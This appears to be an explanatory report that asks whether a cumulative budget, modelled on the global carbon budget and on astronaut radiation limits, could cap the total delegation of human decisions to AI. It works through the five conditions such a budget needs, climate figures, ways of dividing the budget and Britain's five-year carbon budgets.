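# Cumulative carbon budgets as a model for limiting accumulated delegation to AI

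## What a cumulative budget needs in order to work

A cumulative budget caps the total of something over all time, rather than in any one year. The best-known example is the carbon budget. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a finite number of tonnes, which governments can count down and share out. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Most delegation happens in small pieces, as when a manager lets a program rank job applicants or a programmer accepts code without reading it. If no single handover is dangerous by itself, a regulator who examines them one by one will approve them all, which raises the question of whether someone could cap the total instead.

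Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. They argue that AI could replace this participation bit by bit, without a takeover, and think the resulting loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. Others have criticized such gradual scenarios, for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

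### Flow and stock

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tonnes emitted per year or decisions handed over per day. A stock is the amount that past flows have built up at a given moment. LSE's *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?* uses the usual example of a bathtub, in which the tap is the flow in, the drain is the flow out, and the water in the tub is the stock. The person at the tap controls only the flow in, but whether the tub overflows depends on the water level.

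A rate limit caps the amount in each period, while a cumulative budget caps the total, however long it takes to reach. A rate limit can still allow a large total, as radiation safety shows. In the late 1980s radiation workers could receive up to 50 millisieverts a year (the millisievert is a unit of dose that weights different kinds of radiation by the harm they do). Someone who received the full allowance every year of a 50-year career could reach 2,500 millisieverts, according to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021). Astronauts have a career limit, which the European, Canadian and Russian space agencies set at 1,000 millisieverts, whether the dose comes from one long mission or five short ones. *Balancing a budget or running a deficit?* (Asayama, Hulme and Markusson, 2021) describes how the carbon budget made the same change in climate policy, from a problem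 of yearly rates to a problem of totals.

### When a rate limit is enough

Which kind of limit makes sense depends mostly on how long the units last. A course text in environmental economics, *Chapter 9 Regulation Over Time*, gives the rule for a pollutant that accumulates:

$$s_t = \beta s_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the stock in year $t$, $e_t$ is the amount added that year, and $\beta$ (between 0 and 1) is the share of last year's stock that survives.

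Suppose 10 units arrive every year. If none disappear, the stock grows by 10 a year without end. If half the stock disappears each year before the new 10 arrive, the stock grows more and more slowly and levels off at 20, where the yearly loss is also 10. In general, if $e$ units arrive each year and a fraction $\beta < 1$ of the stock remains from one year to the next, the stock levels off at $e/(1-\beta)$.

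| Share of the stock that survives each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 100 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 99 percent | 10 | 19.9 | 29.7 | 95.6 | 634 | 1,000 |
| Half | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 | 20 |

For the stock that halves, a rate limit is enough. A regulator who wants the level to stay below 12 can allow 6 units a year without tracking the total. A cumulative budget would do worse. A budget of 1,000 units would allow 10 units a year for a century, which leaves a stock of 20, but it would also allow all 1,000 units in a single year, which produces a stock of 1,000.

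In the row for 99 percent, the stock eventually levels off, but for the first decade it is almost indistinguishable from a stock that never decays. Whether units count as persistent therefore depends on whether they fade within the time that people are planning for. For AI, this is mostly unsettled. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) treats persistence as something to measure case by case, since a change that AI use leaves in a person may last, fade or reverse once the use ends.

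### The five conditions

Persistence is one of five conditions that have to hold before a cumulative budget is a sensible way to limit something:

1. There is a unit that someone can count.
2. The units persist, so that past ones still matter.
3. The outcome is roughly proportional to the total, and the same total leads to the same outcome whatever the order or speed.
4. The units are interchangeable, with the same effect whoever produces them and wherever.
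5. There is an agreed limit on the outcome.

When all five hold, the arithmetic is simple. If each unit adds the same harm $k$, a limit $L$ on the harm gives a budget of $B = L/k$ units, and the remaining budget is $B$ minus the units already used. The career cap of 1,000 millisieverts corresponds to a 5 percent risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer. At that ratio, an agency that accepts only a 3 percent risk should allow 600 millisieverts. NASA was proposing about that limit in 2021, although it used its own risk model to reach the figure.

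Delegated decisions are harder to count than astronauts' radiation doses, which dosimeters measure, because decisions have no natural size. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that a person can give an AI system a broad objective and leave the system to break it into smaller tasks. A request to plan a holiday could count as one handover or as the forty choices of trains and hotels inside it. When regulators cannot measure a harm directly, they often cap a proxy, meaning a quantity they can count instead. NASA's proposal did this openly by setting a limit on radiation dose based on a 3 percent risk of death. How well such a limit works depends on how closely the count tracks the harm.

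That ratio has to stay constant, which requires proportionality. The standard limits on radiation at work are based on a model in which risk rises linearly with dose, starting from zero, so the total harm equals the sum of the harms from the separate doses. If harm instead stayed negligible up to some threshold and then jumped, a regulator could still set a cap safely below the threshold, but only if someone knew where it was. The early units would do almost no harm and the unit that crossed the threshold would do most of it, so there would be no fair price for a share of the budget and no way to predict the effect of a small overshoot. Delegation could follow this pattern. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which human ability holds up for a while and then collapses abruptly, with almost no recovery.

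Path independence allows history to matter, as long as the order of events does not. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) separates processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the events themselves do. One example is an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance that the next ball is maroon depends on how many maroon balls have come up so far, but not on when they came up, so a running total is enough to calculate it. A budget can work for this kind of process, but not for one in which early events set up forces that make later ones more likely or more harmful, so that ten units in one order do more damage than the same ten in another.

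The decaying stock is not path independent either. If half of it disappears each year, adding 20 units last year and none this year leaves 10, while adding none last year and 20 this year leaves 20. So a stock that doesn't persist usually isn't path independent. Astronauts' radiation doses are a mixed case. The career limit addresses cancer risk, but every space agency also sets separate limits on acute exposure, because a large dose in a short time can injure tissue once it passes a threshold.

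Different quantities can often be made interchangeable with a conversion rate. Anthracyclines are cancer drugs that damage the heart, so doctors cap the cumulative dose that a patient receives. If a patient has had two of these drugs, doctors convert both doses into equivalent amounts of one drug, doxorubicin, to get a single total. *Variability in anthracycline dose conversions and cardiotoxicity monitoring* reports that the conversion factors are not standard. The caps also vary. European oncology guidelines cap one such drug, epirubicin, at 720 milligrams per square metre of body surface, while some British hospital protocols allow up to 1,000. Two careful hospitals could therefore disagree about how much budget the same patient has left.

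Decisions differ far more than these drugs do. Tomašev and colleagues list ways delegated tasks vary, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, can't be undone. A regulator could weight each kind of decision and add up the weighted units, but the total would then depend mostly on the weights, and people would fight over them. NASA faced a small version of this choice. Its existing radiation standard allowed about 180 millisieverts for a 30-year-old woman and about 700 for a 60-year-old man, because the estimated risk from the same dose differs with age and sex. The proposed standard set a single limit for everyone, based on the risk to a 35-year-old woman.

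A cumulative budget also needs a limit, which measurement alone cannot set. NASA's 3 percent dates from 1989, when an American advisory council on radiation compared astronauts with workers in "less safe" jobs such as farming and construction, whose lifetime risk of a fatal accident was 2 to 5 percent. The National Academies committee suggested that the figure might need revisiting, partly because those jobs have become safer. Other agencies accept 5 percent. Somebody also has to manage the budget. Asayama and colleagues observe that the word implies a "budget manager" who watches over the balance, a role nobody fills for the world's carbon. An astronaut's employer fills it by assigning missions, and NASA can also grant a waiver.

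### Handing over, depending, and losing the way back

This report starts with a broad definition of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a narrower one, in which handing over a task also means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. The broad definition suits a budget better, because a person who follows a chatbot's advice has usually transferred no formal authority but may still be giving something up. But it also makes it more important to distinguish three things that people tend to confuse: the decisions handed over, dependence on the system, and the loss of the ability to take the decisions back.

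Decisions delegated to AI are a flow. Anyone with access to the logs could in principle add them up, but the total measures a stock only if each delegation has a lasting effect.

Dependence concerns what would happen if the system stopped working tomorrow, and it may be heavy without any lasting damage. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that people may do worse after losing a tool simply because the tool was useful, so the drop alone is not evidence that using it changed them. A driver whose satellite navigation fails may get lost because she has no map in the car, and a map would solve that problem. If she has also lost the ability to read one, the problem will take longer to fix.

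The loss of the ability to take decisions back would make a total worth capping. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose testing for this loss by asking whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, not just whether they have a nominal right to do so. An organisation may have the legal authority and the physical means to turn a system off but no workable alternative to it. Each handover that led to this position could have been reasonable. Delegation does not automatically cause the loss, because retained expertise and rehearsed fallback procedures keep it reversible. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for individuals. Someone who delegates a task but keeps the skill, or who knows what she has traded away, is being efficient. The problem arises when someone prefers to keep delegating, can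 no longer do the task to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss.

These three can vary independently. A hospital might hand over ten thousand appointment bookings a day and keep a few clerks who could take the work back next week. A pensions ministry might hand over one job, the calculation of entitlements, and let go the only staff who understood the rules. The hospital has delegated far more, but the ministry would find it much harder to take the work back. A cap on the number of handovers would restrict the hospital but not the ministry. Anyone who wants to budget delegation must first identify a candidate stock, something that handovers build up or use up, such as lost skill or code that nobody understands, and then show that the count of handovers tracks it.

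## The global carbon budget

Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions track the warming they cause closely enough for a cap on the total to make sense. Much of the evidence dates from 2009, when groups led by Myles Allen, Damon Matthews, Malte Meinshausen and Kirsten Zickfeld published papers that Asayama and colleagues count among the foundations of the carbon budget. Before then, a common approach was to pick a concentration at which atmospheric carbon dioxide might settle and estimate the eventual warming. Those estimates were very uncertain, which made it hard to choose a target.

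Allen's group looked at total emissions instead. They ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle, constrained by observations and by the output of more detailed models, through a wide range of emission pathways. Peak warming depended on the total carbon dioxide emitted, and hardly at all on the timing or peak rate of emissions. For a total of one trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of which people had already emitted by 2009, the most likely peak warming from carbon dioxide was 2 °C, with a 5 to 95 percent range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. Though this range is wide, the group could estimate the peak more precisely than the warming at a fixed concentration. They concluded that a limit on total emissions would probably be more robust to scientific uncertainty than a limit on the rate or the concentration.

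Matthews, Gillett and colleagues (2009), in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, divided warming by total carbon emissions and found that the ratio stayed roughly constant, regardless of the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or how fast it was changing. They built on three earlier results from climate models: a tonne of emissions causes about the same warming whether the air already holds a little carbon dioxide or a lot, the total that people can emit before the climate stabilizes does not depend on when they emit it, and the warming from a single burst of emissions stays about the same for decades to centuries. They used observations to estimate the ratio at 1.0 to 2.1 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon, but warned that it could be higher because of uncertainty about air pollution and land use.

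Climate scientists now call this ratio the transient climate response to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, or TCRE. They mostly measure emissions in gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) of carbon dioxide rather than carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 2009 range is therefore about 0.27 to 0.57 °C per 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a central value of 0.45 °C. It is an annual update of the main figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

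Researchers test the carbon budget by holding total emissions fixed, varying their timing, and checking whether the amount of warming changes. Someone could in principle do the same for delegation by comparing organisations that handed over the same number of decisions at different speeds. Climate scientists had the advantage of models in which they could simulate the same century repeatedly.

### Why the line is nearly straight

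The relation between total emissions and warming has three links, and TCRE is their product:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{E} = \frac{\Delta C}{E} \times \frac{F}{\Delta C} \times \frac{\Delta T}{F}$$

Here $E$ is total emissions, $\Delta C$ is the resulting rise in the concentration of carbon dioxide, $F$ is the extra heating this rise produces (radiative forcing), and $\Delta T$ is the warming at the surface. Of the three ratios on the right, the first and third rise as emissions add up, while the second falls.

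The first ratio depends on how much of the gas stays in the air. Land and ocean absorb roughly half of what people emit. Despite its name, *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) mainly tracks where each year's carbon went. Of the 42.8 Gt of carbon dioxide people emitted in 2025, about 16 Gt stayed in the atmosphere, land took up 13 Gt and the ocean 12 Gt, with about 2 Gt unexplained. The land's share varies from year to year. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that it reached a record in 2025, after the 2023–24 El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) had weakened it, and that the current El Niño will probably weaken it again in 2027. Over the long run, land and ocean absorb a smaller share as total emissions grow, so later tonnes raise the concentration more than earlier ones did.

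The second ratio falls because heating grows with the logarithm of the concentration:

$$F = \alpha \ln\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is the concentration before industrialization and $\alpha$ is a constant. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to about 428 in 2026, an increase of 150. By this formula, another 150 parts per million would add only about 70 percent as much heating as the first 150 did. On its own, this would make each new tonne less harmful than the one before, and the line would flatten.

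The third ratio depends on the ocean, which takes up about 90 percent of the heat that greenhouse gases trap. *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) notes that the ocean absorbs both heat and carbon less efficiently as it warms. The weaker carbon uptake raises the first ratio, and the weaker heat uptake raises the third. Together, these increases roughly offset the weaker heating per tonne.

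The ocean is also why temperature roughly holds steady once emissions stop. It keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, so the concentration in the air falls, which cools the planet by about as much as the delayed warming of the deep ocean heats it. If the concentration stayed constant instead, the surface would keep warming for centuries while the deep ocean caught up. Climate scientists call the remaining temperature change after emissions stop the zero emissions commitment. As Asayama and colleagues report, models disagree about whether it is slightly positive or slightly negative, but the evidence points to a value near zero. The warming already caused then lasts for centuries to a millennium, unless someone removes carbon dioxide from the air.

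So the warming persists even though the gas gradually leaves the atmosphere. An accumulated effect can be worth capping even if the units people count do not themselves accumulate, provided that each unit has a lasting effect.

### Where the line bends

Both cancellations are approximate, and no physical law requires them. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) points out that the accuracy of a constant TCRE depends on the model and on the emissions scenario. In the model used in *Young People's Burden* (2016), for example, TCRE in 2100 was 1.54 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon if emissions stayed constant, 1.31 if they fell by 3 percent a year, and 1.25 if they fell by 6 percent a year. The last figure is almost a fifth lower than the first.

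The calculation probably overstates the effect of timing. It multiplies a fixed warming response by the share of emitted carbon still in the air in 2100. This accounts for the extra time sinks have to absorb carbon when emissions come early, but not for the delayed ocean warming that occurs over the same time. Even without a correction for this, all three figures are well within the range of 0.8 to 2.5 °C that the IPCC gave in 2013. Scientists are much less sure how much warming each tonne of carbon causes than whether warming rises linearly with total emissions.

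The relation between cumulative emissions and temperature is less certain when carbon dioxide is being removed than when it is being emitted. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* examines a case in which emissions shift over 200 years from a positive rate to an equally large negative one, so that the net total is zero. Even if removals after an overshoot bring the total back to its earlier level, temperature may not retrace its path, because sinks and the deep ocean are still responding to what happened earlier. Depending on how much of the eventual warming has already appeared, removing a tonne can undo more or less warming than emitting a tonne caused. Forster and colleagues think the two effects are probably about equal for a small overshoot, but cite model studies in which the symmetry weakens for large ones. A government that plans to exceed its carbon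 budget by a few hundred gigatonnes and remove the excess later is therefore relying on the less certain part of the relation.

Thawing permafrost is another complication, since it releases carbon that standard estimates of TCRE leave out. The line also describes the global average better than particular places. Local temperatures mostly follow it, but *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* identifies exceptions in the Arctic and in regions where air pollution differs between scenarios.

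### From a temperature limit to a number of tonnes

If warming is proportional to total emissions, the budget is the warming still available divided by the warming per tonne. In practice, scientists first set aside some of the available warming for other causes:

$$B = \frac{T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{so far}} - T_{\text{non-CO}_2} - T_{\text{after zero}}}{\text{TCRE}} - E_{\text{feedbacks}}$$

$B$ is the remaining carbon budget, the carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of staying under the limit. $T_{\text{so far}}$ is the warming that people have caused since 1850–1900. $T_{\text{non-CO}_2}$ is the warming still to come from everything other than carbon dioxide. $T_{\text{after zero}}$ is the zero emissions commitment, and $E_{\text{feedbacks}}$ allows for permafrost thaw and similar effects that the other terms don't include.

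A rough version needs only two measurements. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.13 °C below a limit of 1.5 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, that allows

$$\frac{1.5 - 1.37}{0.45} \times 1{,}000 \approx 290 \text{ Gt}$$

Forster and colleagues estimate the remaining budget at 130 Gt from the start of 2026. Most of the difference comes from the non-CO2 term. Burning fossil fuels releases aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. When people burn less coal and oil, the air contains fewer aerosols, so they offset less of the warming.

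The published calculation starts from the average warming over 2016–2025, which was 1.24 °C, and treats it as the level at the middle of that decade. From that point it allows another 0.10 °C for non-CO2 warming, and it includes no further warming after emissions reach zero:

$$\frac{1.5 - 1.24 - 0.10}{0.45} \times 1{,}000 \approx 360 \text{ Gt}$$

People emitted 213 Gt from the middle of the decade to its end, and Forster and colleagues subtract 7 Gt more for feedbacks. The rounded inputs leave about 136 Gt, which presumably differs from the published 130 Gt because of rounding.

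Combining the two methods by subtracting 0.10 °C from the 0.13 °C that remained in 2025 would count some warming twice, because part of the 0.10 °C has already happened and is included in the 1.37 °C. The result, less than 70 Gt, would be too low. The 213 Gt emitted since the middle of the decade account for roughly 0.10 °C of the rise from 1.24 to 1.37 °C, so other causes added about 0.03 °C. That leaves about 0.07 °C of non-CO2 warming still to come, equivalent to roughly 150 Gt. Subtracting this and the 7 Gt for feedbacks from 290 Gt gives about the same answer as the published method.

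At the 2025 rate of about 42 Gt a year, 130 Gt would last a little more than three years from the start of 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 Gt for 2026, which would use about a third of the budget. Human-caused warming may take slightly longer to reach the limit, getting there around 2030 at the recent pace of 0.27 °C per decade. Forster and colleagues do not expect the budget to run out exactly when warming reaches the limit, because the budget allows for non-CO2 warming, which follows a different timeline.

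### How firm the number is

The 130 Gt comes with a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Anyone who wants better odds has to accept a smaller budget, as the estimates from Forster and colleagues show (in Gt of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026):

| Temperature limit | 17% chance of staying below | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
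| 2.0 °C | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The budget for an 83 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C was less than one year's emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a website that presents the same estimates, projected that this budget would run out during 2026.

These odds reflect only uncertainty about TCRE. The 30 Gt figure implies a TCRE of about 0.64, some 40 percent above the central value. That increase shrinks the budget by more than three quarters because the 220 Gt that Forster and colleagues subtract at the end hardly depends on TCRE.

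Other uncertainties are just as large. The central estimate assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about 50 percent, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide, which forms aerosols, by about 80 percent. Depending on how those cuts turn out, the budget could be about 200 Gt higher or lower, a margin bigger than the budget. The amount of warming people have already caused is also uncertain. For 2016–2025 the estimate is 1.24 °C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and an error of only 0.1 °C would shift the budget by about 220 Gt.

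Errors of this size mattered less when the remaining budget was several times larger. They don't shrink as emissions use up the budget, so the estimate's relative error is largest when governments are closest to the limit. Any cumulative budget that depends on an uncertain measure of past harm will probably have this problem.

With all these uncertainties included, some budgets are negative for low temperature limits and high odds of staying within them. A negative budget means that the world would end up above the limit even if emissions stopped today, and could get back below it only by removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

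The estimate has also fallen from the IPCC's 500 Gt, counted from the start of 2020, to 130 Gt, both at 50 percent odds, according to *Key indicators of global climate change 2025*, a graphic that accompanies the Forster paper. Emissions between 2020 and 2025 account for about 250 Gt of the 370 Gt drop. Better modelling of aerosols removed about 100 Gt, because it showed that cleaner air would lead to more warming. A newer set of scenarios removed about 10 Gt, and higher than expected recent warming a few tens of Gt more. Roughly a third of the fall therefore came from revised science rather than new emissions.

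Revisions can also go the other way. A year earlier the estimate was also 130 Gt, even though people emitted about 42 Gt in between. According to Climate Change Tracker, scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. The Global Carbon Project's estimate for 1.5 °C also fell by less than half a year's emissions, from the 170 Gt that Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) reported a year before to 150 Gt now. Without the year's emissions, both new estimates would have been higher.

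These changes make the budget awkward to use as a legal allowance. If a government had promised its industries fixed shares of the 500 Gt in 2020, it would since have had to choose between reducing those shares, although the industries had done nothing wrong, and accepting a greater chance of exceeding the temperature limit.

### Methane

A cumulative budget suits methane poorly because methane stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade, though it is a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. If its average lifetime is ten years, about 37 percent of a release remains after ten years, 5 percent after thirty, and less than 1 percent after fifty. A steady source therefore builds up a stock of no more than roughly ten years' emissions. Methane's warming depends mainly on the current rate of emissions, as Asayama and colleagues explain, so a regulator can learn very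 little from the total emitted since the industrial revolution.

The two gases respond quite differently to the same policy:

| What people do with emissions | Warming from carbon dioxide | Warming from methane |
|---|---|---|
| Hold them steady | Keeps rising | Roughly levels off |
| Halve them | Keeps rising, about half as fast | Falls towards half its former level |
| Stop them | Stays about where it is | Mostly fades over some decades |

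For this reason, some climate scientists recommend managing the gases in two baskets, with a cap on total carbon dioxide emissions and a limit on the emission rate of short-lived gases. They also warn against using methane cuts to gain time for reducing carbon dioxide. Cutting methane today slows warming over the next few years, but it helps lower peak warming only if the cut is still in place when carbon dioxide emissions approach zero. If a country cuts methane for twenty years and then lets it rise again, the cut does little to lower the peak, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide that is never emitted lowers the peak regardless of when the saving occurs.

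Methane still affects the carbon budget through the non-CO2 term, because more methane at the time of peak warming leaves less room for carbon dioxide. The research in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) concludes that net-zero carbon dioxide will not keep peak warming well below 2 °C without deep methane cuts.

Nitrous oxide falls in between. It lasts more than a century, so over a few decades it behaves almost like a gas that never decays. *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020) links path independence to a sufficiently rapid emissions cycle. A cumulative budget can therefore suit a gas if people emit most of it before much has decayed. The loss of a skill to AI would behave like methane if the skill returned after a few months of practice.

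### How carbon dioxide meets the five conditions

1. People can count the units, with some difficulty. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 8 percent for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, but at 70 percent for emissions from land use, such as deforestation. Governments and scientists also disagree about what belongs in the count. National inventories treat land as a net sink of 3.8 Gt a year over the past decade, while the scientific accounts treat it as a source of about 5 Gt. The main reason is that governments credit themselves with extra forest growth on managed land, which scientists class as natural. The gap of almost 9 Gt is about a fifth of the world's yearly emissions, so anyone who sets national reports against the scientific budget will think that it is lasting longer than it is.

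2. The effect persists. The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, which is far beyond the period that any climate policy covers.

3. Warming is close to proportional to the total, and timing makes little difference while emissions are positive. This condition is the least obvious of the five, and researchers needed climate models to establish it. It becomes less secure if people emit far too much and then try to reverse the damage.

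4. The units are interchangeable. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from a cement works in India has the same effect on global temperature as a tonne from a car in Canada. A tonne from coal does often come with sulphur that cools the planet for a few days, but the calculation handles this separately. Interchangeability makes it possible to divide the budget among countries, though it does not determine who should get how much.

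5. There is an agreed limit, but a loose one. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments undertook to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The agreement does not specify the odds. At 50 percent, a limit of 1.5 °C leaves 130 Gt and a limit of 2 °C leaves 1,050 Gt, so the choice between the treaty's two numbers matters more than almost anything that scientists could still discover about TCRE.

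## Dividing the budget among countries and generations

Because tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, governments could divide the remaining 130 Gt in any proportions without changing the warming that results. They therefore cannot use physics to decide how much each country should get, or how to spread the budget over time. Peak warming is about the same whether people use up the budget in three years or thirty, but if they use it up in three, a child born today would grow up with nothing left to emit.

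### Rules for dividing it

One option, known as grandfathering, is to give each country a share of the remaining budget equal to its share of current emissions. Every country then starts from where it is, but the countries that emit the most also receive the most. An alternative is to give each person an equal share. According to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024), grandfathering would leave many poorer countries with limited access to energy and development, while equal shares would require steep cuts in many rich ones.

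If $B$ is the global budget, $E_i$ a country's current emissions and $P_i$ its population, the two rules are

$$B_i = B \times \frac{E_i}{E_{\text{world}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_i = B \times \frac{P_i}{P_{\text{world}}}$$

Divided among about 8.2 billion people, 130 Gt comes to roughly 16 tonnes each. That share has to last indefinitely, but average emissions are about 5 tonnes per person per year.

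Germany shows what the choice of rule means for a high emitter. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) put the country at 1.1 percent of the world's population and 2 percent of its carbon dioxide emissions. For comparison, imagine a country with the same population and a tenth of the emissions:

| | Germany | Low-emitting country of the same size |
|---|---|---|
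| Share by current emissions | 2.6 Gt (29 tonnes per person) | 0.26 Gt (2.9 tonnes per person) |
| How long it lasts at current rates | 3 years | 3 years |
| Equal share per person | 1.4 Gt (16 tonnes per person) | 1.4 Gt (16 tonnes per person) |
| How long it lasts at current rates | 1.7 years | 17 years |

Supporters of either grandfathering or the per-person rule can call it equal treatment, because grandfathering gives every country the same number of years at its current rate of emissions, while the per-person rule gives everyone the same number of tonnes.

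Both rules ignore past emissions. Under a rule of historical responsibility, countries that have emitted more get less of what remains. Suppose two countries with equal populations share a total budget of 100 units, and one has already used 60 and the other 10. Equal shares of the remaining 30 would be 15 each. Equal shares of the original 100 would be 50 each, so the first country has already emitted 10 too many and the second is entitled to 40 more, but only 30 remain. The first country would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or compensate the second in some other way.

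*The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) notes the objection that past emitters did not know what their emissions would do. Starting the count in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, would answer much of that objection, but it would also leave out emissions from most of the industrial revolution. Governments would also have to agree on which emissions belong to whom. The usual method in United Nations climate negotiations assigns emissions to the country where they occur, so if a German buyer imports steel, the emissions from making it count against the country that made it.

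Under a rule based on ability to pay, rich countries bear more of the burden whatever their history. This often gives the same result as a rule based on historical responsibility, because countries that industrialized early tend to be rich. The results differ for a country that became rich recently, which would bear a larger burden under ability to pay than under historical responsibility.

Gradual convergence is a compromise in which countries start with shares based on current emissions and move to equal shares per person by an agreed date. The result depends largely on how quickly they use the budget in the meantime. If world emissions fell in a straight line from their present level to zero, 130 Gt would last about six years. With a 20-year convergence period, the shares would hardly change in that time. Germany would receive about 2.5 Gt, nearly as much as under grandfathering, and the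 low-emitting country about 0.4 Gt. A slow transition to equal shares made more difference when the budget was larger.

Economists can also calculate where cuts would cost least, but this doesn't settle what is fair. Van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*, found that every rule they compared except grandfathering gave developed countries smaller budgets than the cheapest global plan would. By most of these rules, a rich country that cuts only as much as the cheapest plan requires does less than its fair share. It could make up the difference by paying for cuts abroad, for instance through tradable permits, since a tonne saved there counts just as much.

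### What countries do without an agreed division

Governments have never agreed on how to divide the global budget. In the Paris Agreement they accepted a common temperature goal, but each country decides its own contribution. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that this arrangement relies on mutual trust, which the treaty tries to support by requiring countries to disclose their measures.

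Nothing ensures that the national contributions fit within the global total. In the example above, Germany and the low-emitting country together receive about 2.9 Gt under either rule. But if Germany bases its share on current emissions and the other country bases its own on equal shares, they claim 4.0 Gt between them, which is about 40 percent too much, even though each can cite a respectable principle.

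The budget has nevertheless been useful as an argument. Asayama and colleagues describe how scientists present it as the physical basis for net-zero targets, since a finite total means that net emissions must eventually stop. Campaigners who want investors to sell their fossil fuel shares also cite it. According to Asayama and colleagues, the number carries authority because it looks like a physical limit that politicians cannot adjust. A national share has less of that authority because someone had to choose the rule that produced it.

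A net-zero date alone doesn't limit total emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year from 2026. If its emissions fall steadily to zero by 2050, it emits 1,200 units in all. If they stay at 100 until 2045 and then fall steadily to zero over five years, it emits 2,150, even though it still meets the 2050 target. To control the total, a government also has to limit emissions along the way.

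### Britain's five-year budgets

British ministers have had to do this since Parliament passed the *Climate Change Act 2008*. The Act sets a target for 2050, which was originally an 80 percent cut from 1990 levels and has been net zero since 2019. Ministers must cap the country's total emissions in each five-year period until 2050. They have to set each cap about twelve years before the period starts, so a government usually binds its successors more than itself.

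An independent statutory body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget. The responsible minister then proposes a budget to Parliament, which must approve it, and publishes reasons if it differs from the committee's advice. The committee and the minister must consider climate science as well as technology, the economy, public finances, fuel poverty, energy supplies and international circumstances.

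The seventh and latest budget covers 2038–2042. In February 2025 the committee recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect. The minister accepted that figure in a statement published in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). Parliament approved it on 24 June, six days before the legal deadline, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*. In July the government had not yet published its plan for meeting the budget.

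The government's page *Carbon Budgets* gives the figures for all seven:

| Budget | Period | Limit (Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 36 below |
| Second | 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 384 below |
| Third | 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 391 below |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | 1,950 | Final statement due by May 2029 |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 1,725 | |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 965 | |
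| Seventh | 2038–2042 | 535 | |

The sixth and seventh budgets include Britain's share of international aviation and shipping, which the earlier ones leave out.

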